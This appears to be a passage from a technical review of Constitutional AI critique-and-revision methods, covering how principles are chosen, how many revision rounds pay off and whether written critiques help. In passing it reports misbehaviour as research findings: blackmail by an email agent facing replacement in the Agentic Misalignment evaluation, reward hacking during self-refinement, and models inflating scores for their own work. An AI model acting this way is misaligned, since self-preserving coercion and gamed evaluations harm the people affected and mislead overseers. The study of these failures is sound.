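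A developer can also choose the principle first and then write a prompt to suit it. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar et al., 2026) draws a section of a model spec at random and has a model write a pair of questions that test it. The questions differ in one fact that changes what a good answer would be, such as whether the user has authorisation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also starts from rules and has a model write questions to which they apply. This guarantees that the principle fits the prompt, but it doesn't help a developer who already has a set of red-team prompts.

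*SPRI* (2025) has a model write new principles for each prompt. The model drafts a set, a critic gives feedback, and the model refines the set until it is suitable. The model then uses these principles to write its answer, and again to criticise and improve it. The principles should fit each prompt well, but people can't read them all in advance as they can a short constitution.

The remaining option is to show the model all the principles and have it judge which ones matter. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* uses a prompt in which the model decides whether to keep or revise an answer by considering which principles the answer violates, which it upholds only weakly and which are irrelevant. The model is told to keep an answer if its remaining faults are trivial. It is also warned to evaluate the assistant's reply, not the user's topic. Without that warning, a model might criticise a good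 refusal because the question was about something terrible.

### Checking every principle before revising

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, give the fullest test of this last approach. Their method, also called Reflect, uses a single instruction-tuned model and has three steps:

1. The model answers the prompt with the whole constitution in its instructions.
2. It rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each of the $m$ principles, giving scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$.
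3. If $\min_i s_i < 3$, it writes a critique aimed at the low-scoring principles and then a revision. Otherwise it keeps the first answer.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun for protection. The model lists licensed dealers and other sellers. It then rates its answer 2 for considering all perspectives and 3 or 4 for everything else, so the critique focuses on different views on gun ownership, and the revision adds a paragraph about them.

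The researchers wanted principles that the models had not learned in training, so they wrote two deliberately odd constitutions. One has 12 principles, including using gentle humour, offering postcolonial critiques and considering the consequences for seven generations. The other has 10, such as working major events in US history into every answer. Three models answered 500 red-team prompts for each constitution. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table gives the share of these judgements that were violations.

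| Model | 12 principles: first answer | 12 principles: after Reflect | 10 principles: first answer | 10 principles: after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The model already had the constitution in its prompt when it wrote the first answers, so the drop comes from the later steps. The judge seems adequate for this purpose. In a check with 50 people, it agreed with them about violations 89% of the time on one constitution and 81% on the other, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

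Following the principles more closely did not always improve the answers. In one conversation, a parent is planning a reward chart to get a child to do chores. Mistral scored its sensible first answer 1 on US history. Its revision brought in the Great Depression and suggested using the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape slavery, to illustrate teamwork in the household. The score was correct, because the first answer hadn't mentioned US history, but the principle had no condition on when it applied. Reflect's five-point scale also has no way to mark a principle as irrelevant, whereas the decision prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* does.

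Skipping unnecessary revisions saves computation. With the 12 principles, Reflect used 5 times as many tokens as the first answer alone. Bell and colleagues also adapted a rival method from earlier work on self-correction, and one cycle of it used nearly 10 times as many tokens as the first answer. They call the two methods' violation rates comparable, but Reflect's was nearly twice as high, at 3.5% against 1.8%.

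The model already followed a plain constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and its first answers had a violation rate of 0.27%. One cycle of the rival method raised the rate to 0.6%, while Reflect lowered it to 0.2%. This fits the idea that needless revision does damage, although the figures are tiny. If this test also used 500 prompts, they amount to four, nine and three violations.

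### Fine-tuning on the revised answers

Bell and colleagues designed Reflect to run while a user waits, but its outputs can also serve as training data. They ran it on prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the 12 odd principles, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 revised answers. Half of the training prompts kept the constitution in the instructions. They trained a second copy with DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers, then tested the models without the constitution in the prompt.

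| Model | Average score for following the 12 principles (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini, original | 1.68 |
| After DPO on pairs | 1.70 |
| After SFT on revisions | 4.60 |

SFT brought the model almost to the 4.65 that the full Reflect procedure achieved with the same constitution. This is strong evidence that a modest number of revised answers can teach a model principles it would otherwise ignore. CH-Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, with no gain from SFT on rewrites and a large gain from training on pairs, but their rewrites stayed close to what the model already wrote. Here the revised answers were full of poetry, postcolonial critique and concern for future generations, so the model had far more to imitate.

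DPO probably failed because both answers in each pair followed the principles fairly well, which left little difference to learn from. The rejected answers appear to be Reflect's own first answers, which the model wrote with the constitution in view. On the red-team prompts, such answers already scored 4.55, against 4.65 after revision. The researchers also set a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SFT, so the result is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

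The first answers, written with the constitution in the prompt, score 4.55 before any revision, so training on them might have worked nearly as well as training on the revised answers. Bell and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their SFT result therefore shows the value of the whole procedure but does not isolate the effect of critique and revision.

The score of 4.60 may also overstate the trained model's quality. Running Reflect on the fine-tuned models could give worse results than running it on an ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the look of a good answer and to mention principles by name, which let poor answers pass the self-evaluation. They also think the GPT-4.1 judge probably gives higher scores to answers that list the principles. In one printed sample of this style, the original GPT-4.1-Mini declines a question about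 how to harm people by trolling, with references to a postcolonial perspective, the Buddhist middle way, the Japanese idea of "ma" and seven generations. The revision adds a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives.

Writing a principle for a behaviour does not always produce that behaviour. In another test, Bell and colleagues replaced harmlessness with "harmfulness" in the plain constitution. The answers became more combative, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. A model's earlier safety training evidently carries over into the data it writes. This is reassuring about misuse, but it also means that a safety-trained model's revisions reflect its old training as well as the new constitution.

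### Two constitutions in the same pipeline

*Beyond Preferences*, from January 2026, compares two constitutions of 10 principles each under the same training. One was made with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), in which a language model infers principles from records of which answers people preferred. The other, which the researchers call Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), is based on people's written reasons for their preferences and on survey answers about how AI should behave in general.

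The ICAI constitution is almost entirely about style, with principles on clear structure, detail and engaging language. The GCAI constitution includes some style principles too, but also covers avoiding false or harmful information, impartiality, ethical standards and kindness. The difference comes from the data. People comparing answers from a model that already behaves well rarely see anything dangerous, so safety seldom comes up. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons people gave for preferring an answer and in 10.7% of the survey responses.

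The researchers trained a Mistral 7B model on each constitution and read the two models' answers to 100 red-team prompts. The models handled harm quite differently but scored almost the same on standard benchmarks.

| Measure | GCAI model | ICAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Harm reduction or redirection | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
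| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU), accuracy | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Social bias test (BBQ), accuracy | 42.3% | 42.7% |

The gap in harmful suggestions is about four and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also notable because the loop applied one random principle per draft and only two or three of the 10 GCAI principles deal with harm or ethics, so most GCAI revisions came from critiques about something else. Both pipelines also used the same revision template, which includes an instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

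However, the results can't be attributed to the revisions alone, because the researchers also trained both models with DPO after SFT. They used about 4,000 comparisons, in which GPT-4.1-Mini chose the answer that better fitted a random principle from the relevant constitution. The constitution shaped both stages, and the published results don't separate their effects. The researchers also coded the answers themselves. There is no comparison model trained without a constitution, so the ICAI constitution may have made its model more harmful or may only have failed to make it safer.

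The work also suggests that reviewing a constitution one principle at a time can miss what it leaves out. Of 51 people who saw both constitutions in full, 41 personally preferred the GCAI version. When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set on most measures. Each style principle is reasonable by itself, and only someone reading the whole list would notice that none of the principles address harm.

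### Balance, explanations and wording

Zhang and colleagues varied the content of a constitution more systematically, although they used principle-conditioned generation instead of revision. Qwen 3.6-27B wrote 16 answers to each question with a model spec in the prompt. The researchers kept the answer that best met a set of marking criteria and trained on it without the spec. The full spec, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution, covers safety, ethics and helpfulness and gives the reasons for each principle.

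Two evaluations measured the effects on agents, which are models that act by using tools. AgentHarm contains 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign ones that need the same tools. Training with the full spec cut the score on harmful tasks from 22.6 to 14.8 and left the score on benign tasks almost unchanged, at 76.7. Agentic Misalignment gives the model the role of an email agent that is about to be replaced and has a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail. The *misalignment rate*, the share of scenarios in which the model takes the harmful action, fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

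The constitution without its helpfulness chapter reduced misalignment more than any other version, but the score on benign tasks dropped to 66.8. A version with only the helpfulness chapter had little effect on harmful tasks. The balance of chapters therefore affects how useful the trained model is, even though helping was the right response to half of the training questions.

The 2022 constitution resembles the safety-only spec, since none of its 16 principles concerns helpfulness. Bai and colleagues supplied helpfulness separately, with answers the helpful-only model wrote without any principles. A developer who also runs ordinary requests through the loop would probably need to write helpfulness into the principles.

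Zhang and colleagues also tested a spec cut down to the titles of its principles. It reduced misalignment less than the full spec, and they conclude that detailed explanations help the training carry over to new situations. But a spec with detailed sub-rules in place of the explanations did roughly as well as the full one, so the benefit may come from detail of any kind rather than from reasons in particular. The questions and marking criteria apparently stayed the same for every version, so all of them probably benefited from some guidance based on the full spec, and the spec's content could have a larger effect than measured.

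Even the phrasing of a principle can matter. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that principles describing good behaviour matched human preferences better than principles describing what to avoid. Yet models fine-tuned with Constitutional AI followed the negative principles well and struggled with the positive ones, possibly because a model can satisfy "remove anything illegal" by deleting a passage, whereas being thoughtful depends on the whole answer. By this standard the 2022 principles suited the method, since 14 of the 16 revision requests are about removing, reducing or avoiding something, with the principles on children and on tone as the exceptions.

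## How many rounds of revision are worth running

Bai and colleagues put every red-team prompt through four rounds of critique and revision, but didn't explain why they chose four. Each extra round takes two more model calls per prompt and changes the text the new model is trained to imitate. Whether rounds two to four are worth running depends on what they improve.

### Four rewrites of one answer

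Bai and colleagues show all four rounds of revision for a user's question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful-only model's draft contains advice to go when the store is busy, choose small items that are easy to hide, and avoid expensive goods with security tags.

The first critique is that the response gives practical advice on committing a crime. The first revision removes the harm by dropping all of that advice, strongly discouraging stealing, and suggesting food banks and assistance programs.

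In the second critique, the model calls the new answer perfect and lists its merits. A revision request follows every critique, even a favorable one, so the model rewrites the answer. It replaces "against the law" with "illegal" and adds that a food bank could help with the cost of groceries.

The third critique calls for stronger discouragement and a mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already includes. The third revision opens with the fact that theft is illegal, adds that it would harm other people and the user, and ends with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth revision, written under the children's principle, drops both the mention of illegality and the explicit advice against stealing, and ends with a general line about treating others ethically and respectfully.

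The last version is not clearly better than the first revision. This is only one conversation, but it fits what the researchers saw when they read samples. Most of the improvement came from the first revision. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but the improvement was "less obvious by inspection".

### Scores that rise with every round

The measurements look more favourable to extra rounds. Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with three 52-billion-parameter preference models they had trained on human comparisons, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, and one for both. On red-team prompts, the harmlessness and combined scores rose with each of the four revisions, while the helpfulness score fell.

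Some of the fall in helpfulness scores is intended, because a preference model trained only on helpfulness will score harmful advice, such as good shoplifting tips, highly. This explains the drop at the first revision better than any later drops, since by then there is usually little harmful advice left to remove.

The researchers take the rising harmlessness scores as a sign that further revisions help, but they warn that preference-model scores become less well calibrated at high values. This matters most for the later rounds, because comparing the second revision with the third means ranking two good answers, a task on which their earlier work had found preference models less accurate. Comparing a draft with its first revision is easy, since it usually means comparing a harmful answer with a harmless one.

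A better test is to train models on different numbers of rounds and see how they behave. Bai and colleagues trained such a series, the SL-CAI-$n$ models, with $n$ from 1 to 4, but did not publish a comparison of how the four behaved. Their case for rounds two to four therefore rests on scores given to the training data. A clean test would be to train one model on first revisions only and another on fourth revisions only, with the same helpfulness data, and have people compare the two.

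### How a score can rise while quality does not

Let $q_k$ be the true quality of an answer after round $k$, such as the average rating that careful readers would give it, and let $s_k$ be the score from an automatic judge. The judge's error is $b_k = s_k - q_k$, so

$$s_k - s_{k-1} = (q_k - q_{k-1}) + (b_k - b_{k-1}).$$

A score can rise because the answer improved or because the judge overrates it more. A harmlessness preference model might overrate answers that contain phrases common in harmless answers, such as condemnations, mentions of the law and offers of support. Once the harm is gone, a revising model instructed to remove harm can do little except add more of these phrases. The third grocery revision seems to be an example, although nobody has checked whether this explains the rising scores in general.

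Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the error term directly in *Pride and Prejudice*. They had language models translate 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, into English, then criticise and refine the translations for ten rounds. Each model scored its own work from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, and kept a new version only if it scored higher. The researchers estimated true quality by comparing the output with reference translations, and a graduate student also rated Yoruba translations from before and after the ten rounds.

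On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 rated its first translations an average of 8.1 points higher than the student did, and its final ones 14.6 points higher. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations showed no measurable improvement, so GPT-4's scores for its own work must have risen by about 6.5 points.

For example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do as one about healthy rats developing diabetes. Over two refinements, it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but never corrected the mistake. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

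The refined translations did become more fluent. In another test, the models paraphrased a different system's translations without being told to improve them. Quality fell, yet the models overrated the paraphrases more than the originals. Models apparently rate text higher when it resembles their own writing, and each round of self-revision increases that resemblance.

This exact problem arises when a developer lets the revising model decide which of its own versions to keep. It doesn't affect the harmlessness scores in the 2022 work, because those came from separate preference models trained on human judgements and were not used to select revisions.

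*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 23 college application essays written by people. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model gave the essay feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and a second copy rewrote it. Three people graded each version using the same marking guide as the model, without seeing earlier versions.

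With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. The human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could each see. For GPT-3.5, the gap between model and human scores was clear when the two saw the same number of rounds, but became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. A fresh copy of the judge, shown one essay at a time, also gave scores close to the human ones. This is an argument for having a new instance of the model check the answer in a critique-and-revision loop, without seeing the conversation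 that produced it.

The problem remains with measures that look more objective. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly optimise computer code against an easily computed proxy metric. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one GPU benchmark, the metric improved but performance on the real task did not.

### Gains per round on other tasks

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provides the most cited evidence that several rounds help. One model writes a draft, then gives feedback on it and revises it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. The table shows scores on three tasks, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

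| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The first round produced 74% of the total gain on code and 55% on the concepts task. Madaan and colleagues say that early rounds bring most of the gain on sentiment reversal too, but their figures show slightly more improvement in the second round than in the first. Further rounds probably help on the concepts task because a draft can leave out many separate words, and each round can add a few. An answer that violates several unrelated principles might benefit from extra rounds for the same reason. On tasks with competing criteria, such as inventing acronyms, quality could fall between rounds as one aspect improved and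 another got worse.

Newer tests mostly find that gains end sooner. *ProCrit* (2026) ran five rounds of critique and revision on a sarcasm-detection task. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 81.1 to 83.1 in the first round, then stayed between 82.8 and 83.3. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also tried up to five passes and found that self-revision stopped adding information after the first, so the computation was better used for independent samples or outside checks. *GIER* (2025) found that gains lasted longer on a task of finding evidence for scientific claims. Recall rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, barely changed in the fourth and fell by 0.9% in the fifth.

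The pattern also depends on the model. In *RealCritic* (2025), repeated critique became steadily less effective for three models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but OpenAI's o1-mini kept a strong improvement throughout.

A simple model of repair and damage explains why returns diminish. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are already good, $r$ the chance that a revision fixes a bad answer, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a good one. One round changes $p$ by

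$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,r - p\,h,$$

which is positive only while $p < r/(r+h)$. Each round leaves fewer bad answers to fix and more good ones to spoil.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) provides figures for this formula. On a set of school mathematics problems, one revision by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. Those 44 were 19.1% of the initially correct answers, so $h = 0.19$, and the counts imply that $p$ started at about 17% and $r = 0.35$. If both rates stayed constant, the next three rounds would add about 12, 5 and 3 points, and accuracy could never exceed 65%. In practice $r$ would probably fall, because the mistakes that survive a round are the harder ones.

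The formula also predicts that revision will do harm when drafts are good enough. Always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and method tested on yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on mathematics problems. In the 2022 loop, most drafts are harmful and the first revision usually fixes them, so $p$ is low before the first round and high before the second.

Applying a constitution differs from all of these tasks because a principle specifies what to look for. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by giving 34 models 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields and up to four chances to improve their answers. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist. When models had to find the faults themselves, their scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. *RefineBench* then gave two models the checklist without identifying the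 items their answers had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every item.

| Model | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no checklist | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no checklist | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |

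A checklist of about ten specific items is more detailed than a principle such as "remove harmful content", and it can reveal part of the solution because the researchers wrote it partly from reference answers. Still, of these tests, this one is the closest to revising with a written constitution. It shows that telling a model what to look for can make revision far more effective, and that nearly all of the benefit comes in the first round. For Gemini, the first rewrite gave 89% of the total gain.

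*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to the 2022 loop. It compares four rounds of the original procedure, run on 1,000 adversarial prompts, with a single round in which the model criticised its answer against articles of French criminal law chosen for the type of request. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful drafts | After four constitutional rounds | After one round with relevant laws |
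|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the number of rounds, because the single-round prompt was also stricter and ruled out harmful content even in fiction. But it shows that three extra rounds with randomly drawn principles did not match one round with a well-chosen set of instructions.

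Recent work tends to use few rounds of revision. *Beyond Preferences* and *Constitution or Collapse?* use one critique and one revision per prompt, as does *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), which tests models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Cost and stopping rules

With $k$ rounds, the loop makes $1 + 2k$ model calls per prompt, one for the draft and two per round for the critique and revision. Direct revision needs $1 + k$.

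| Rounds | Calls per prompt | Calls for 100,000 prompts | The same with direct revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 9 | 900,000 | 500,000 |

The 900,000 calls needed for four rounds would be enough to run one round on 300,000 prompts. If the first revision removes most of the harm, a developer who can get more prompts will probably gain more from using them than from running extra rounds. Call counts understate the compute used by methods like Self-Refine, which keep the full history in the prompt, because the model processes more text in each round. The 2022 loop starts each round from a clean conversation, so its rounds use roughly the same amount of compute.

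A developer can also let the number of rounds vary by prompt. The simplest rule is to stop when the critic finds nothing wrong, which would have ended the grocery example after one revision. Self-Refine can stop on a signal in the model's feedback, and Reflect, described earlier, revises only if the model gives its own answer a low score. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge to check replies to people seeking mental health support. The judge either allows a reply or sends it back with feedback, using reference values from counselling sessions that human annotators rated.

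These rules depend on a critic that can tell good answers from bad ones. *Self-Refine* reports a critic that approved too easily, with ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics problems being "everything looks good" 94% of the time. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite failure, in which Self-Refine's performance fell after two rounds because the model could not recognise correct answers and kept changing them. The 2022 constitution would often cause this second failure because it includes requests for the strongest argument against an answer.

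Another rule is to stop when the text stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times with the same prompt. They measured the edit distance $\Delta_t$, the share of characters changed between one version and the next, and fitted the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007.$$

According to this curve, the first revision changes about 6.5% of the text, the second 3% and the third 1.6%. An abstract counts as settled when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the characters and change the word count by less than 3%. On average, abstracts settled after two or three revisions. A Gemini model chose the tenth revision over both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts it judged. This is some evidence for running more than one round, but the comparison left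 out revisions two through nine, so most of the gain could have come in the second or third.

A small edit distance shows only that the text has stopped changing much, and a stable text can still be wrong. The rule also works poorly for the 2022 loop, because each round may introduce a new principle that gives the model a new reason to change the text. In the grocery example, the third and fourth revisions changed the text more than the second did.

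Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, weigh the expected gain from another round against its cost. Let $x$ be the score of the best version so far, $\beta$ the value of a point of score, and $c$ the cost of a round. With at most $N$ rounds, the value of being at round $k$ with score $x$ is

$$V_k(x) = \max\{\,\beta x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\,\}, \qquad V_N(x) = \beta x,$$

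where $x'$ is the best score after one more round. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the expected value of continuing. A developer estimates from past runs how much a round usually adds at each score, then solves the equation backwards from the last round. On 50 coding tasks with ten rounds each, three models made most of their progress in the first three or four rounds, while cost grew in a nearly straight line.

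The coding loop ran every version against a test suite and kept the best one, so a bad revision could waste money but not lower the score. No such test suite exists for judging whether a refusal is thoughtful. The nearest substitute is a fresh instance of the model that checks the first revision against the relevant principles and sends back only the failures. This takes 400,000 calls for 100,000 prompts. If one revision in ten fails, revising and rechecking the failures adds another 20,000 calls, and the total is still less than half the number needed to run four rounds on every prompt.

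## Whether a written critique improves the revision

Each round of the 2022 loop spends one model call on a critique that never reaches the training data. A developer could skip it and have the model rewrite the draft directly from the revision request, which already lists what to remove. Bai and colleagues compared the two procedures. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the worked examples, a critiqued revision is a sample from the first of these distributions and a direct revision is a sample from the second:

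$$p_H(y_1 \mid x, y_0, q, c, r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_H(y_1 \mid x, y_0, r).$$

Both conditions include the revision request $r$, so the comparison measures what a critique adds when the model already has an instruction for the rewrite. It does not measure what the principle itself contributes.

The researchers generated revisions with and without a written critique, using models of several sizes, and scored them all with one 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons. With smaller models, revisions made with a critique generally scored higher. With larger models, the scores were about the same, though revisions made with a critique always scored slightly higher.

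The paper's introduction reports that critiques improve harmlessness compared with direct revision, and doesn't mention model size. The section on the experiment is more cautious, and reports no noticeable difference for large models. The cautious version is more useful to developers today, who will probably run the loop with a model more capable than any in the experiment.

Even the slight lead of critiqued revisions is uncertain, because no person compared the revisions and preference-model scores are least reliable when both answers are good. A critique also puts words such as "harmful" and "unethical" in the model's context just before it rewrites. If the model repeats them, its answer may score higher without being any safer. Bai and colleagues used critiqued revisions in the rest of their work, so they give no results for a model trained on revisions written without a critique.

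### Inaccurate critiques and what they change

The researchers read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

Besides its main objection, the first critique in the grocery-store conversation oddly singles out the harm that stealing candy and gum can do to lower-income communities and store employees. The revision does not address this point. In it, the assistant declines to help and suggests food banks, which the critique never mentioned.

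Other revisions follow their critiques closely. In the wifi conversation, the revision takes its point about privacy from the critique, since the revision request contains nothing about privacy. In the last round of the grocery conversation, the critique recommends simply stating that stealing is wrong, and the revision opens with "Stealing is wrong".

These are only two conversations, but they suggest that the critique affects some parts of a revision more than others. When a draft is plainly harmful, an instruction to remove harm may be enough to make the model decline. The critique can still influence which reasons the model gives, but that would hardly change a harmlessness score. Once the harm is gone, the instruction requires few further changes, and the critique may determine most of what the model revises.

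Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent, but also because this kind of reasoning might help models find subtler harms. The first argument is weakened if critiques are often wrong and the revisions improve regardless, because a critique is then not a reliable record of why the model changed its answer. For example, someone who read the first grocery critique would expect a revision about the effects of petty theft on poor neighbourhoods.

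Critiques can still help people who check the data. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted, which people found 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with the critiques and 73% without. A developer who wants this benefit could revise directly and generate critiques only for the sample that people will read.

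### What wrong, shuffled and blank critiques would reveal

A critique might improve the revision by locating the fault, so that the model knows what to change. Writing the critique might also let the model reason about the draft before writing a new answer, which could help even if its conclusions are partly wrong. Or the critique might have no effect, and the request to revise might cause all of the improvement.

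A developer could separate these explanations by changing only the critique. The developer could substitute a wrong critique, which describes a fault the draft doesn't have; a shuffled critique, which comes from another conversation; or a blank one, which contains no criticism. The table compares the expected result in each case with direct revision.

| Critique supplied | If critiques locate faults | If critiques provide useful reasoning | If the revision request does the work |
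|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Better | Better | Same |
| Wrong | Worse, because the model fixes the wrong thing | Possibly still better | Same |
| Shuffled | Same or worse | Same or worse | Same |
| Blank | Same | Same | Same |

The wrong critique is the most informative case because it is the only one where the two explanations, locating faults and reasoning about the draft, predict different results. With 1,000 prompts, the test would take only 8,000 model calls: 1,000 drafts, 1,000 ordinary critiques, 1,000 deliberately wrong critiques and 5,000 revisions (for each prompt, one direct revision and four with the different critiques). The shuffled critiques need no extra calls because the developer can reuse the ordinary ones.

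Bai and colleagues compared only the model's own critiques with no critique. For large models, the results were nearly the same, which suggests that the request to revise accounts for most of the improvement. Their observation about inaccurate critiques also supports this, but it comes from comparing revisions with drafts. To learn whether accuracy matters, someone would have to separate accurate critiques from inaccurate ones and compare the revisions that followed each kind with direct revisions of the same drafts.

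Challenging a model's answer without saying what is wrong with it can make the model do worse on questions that have a right answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that performance dropped when a user challenged a model's answer. But experiments on summaries show that asking for a better version of a piece of writing can improve it, even without specific feedback.

### Whether rewrites use the feedback

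Some of the clearest evidence comes from feedback written by people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first checked whether models could follow feedback at all. They gave GPT-3 models sentences containing up to ten offensive words, with an instruction to remove up to three specific ones. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and the smaller ones about 1%.

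The researchers then wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and had the largest instruction-tuned model rewrite them. They sampled 20 rewrites of each summary and kept the one most similar to the feedback. These rewrites used at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time. Rewrites by a model that hadn't seen the feedback made at least one of the suggested changes 15% of the time.

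A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) reported a larger experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They paid annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each summary. For 500 posts, other people compared the rewrites with the original summaries and checked whether each rewrite dealt with that shortcoming. The percentages below have standard errors of about 2 points.

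| Rewrite | Preferred to the original summary | Fixed the main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

If rewriting made no difference, the preference rate would be 50%. Rewriting without feedback raised it by 9.4 points, and adding feedback raised it by another 4.5. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the instruction to write something better. If we treat the two groups as independent, the extra 4.5 points are only about 1.5 standard errors.

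The feedback had a much clearer effect on what the model changed, raising the share of rewrites that fixed the main shortcoming by 19 points, or about six standard errors. This supports the idea that a critique can locate a fault, but locating it correctly may improve overall quality only modestly. These critiques were better than a model's own would usually be, because people who had read the post wrote them.

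Some of the apparent benefit of careful selection in the last row could come from length. When a model chose the rewrite that best incorporated the feedback, people preferred its choice to a random rewrite 56% of the time. Choosing the longest rewrite did better, at 65%.

A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the selected rewrites wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model fine-tuned on the original summaries. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on rewrites made without feedback, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

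### Model-written critiques against direct refinement

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques written by the model itself. They trained models on human examples of summarising one aspect of a text, judging whether a summary has flaws, writing a critique, and rewriting a summary with or without a critique. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewrite adds that the kingdom is in *Minecraft*.

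When the model wrote only one critique per summary, rewriting from the critique did not clearly beat rewriting directly. Critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. More critiques led to better rewrites, although the results were noisy.

Choosing among critiques uses extra computation, so a fair comparison should also give direct rewriting extra computation. When the researchers generated eight direct rewrites and kept the one the model judged least flawed, the results were at least competitive with critique-based revisions and possibly better. Their list of contributions and the introduction to the 2022 Constitutional AI paper both present the comparison more favourable to critiques, in which only the critiques benefit from selection.

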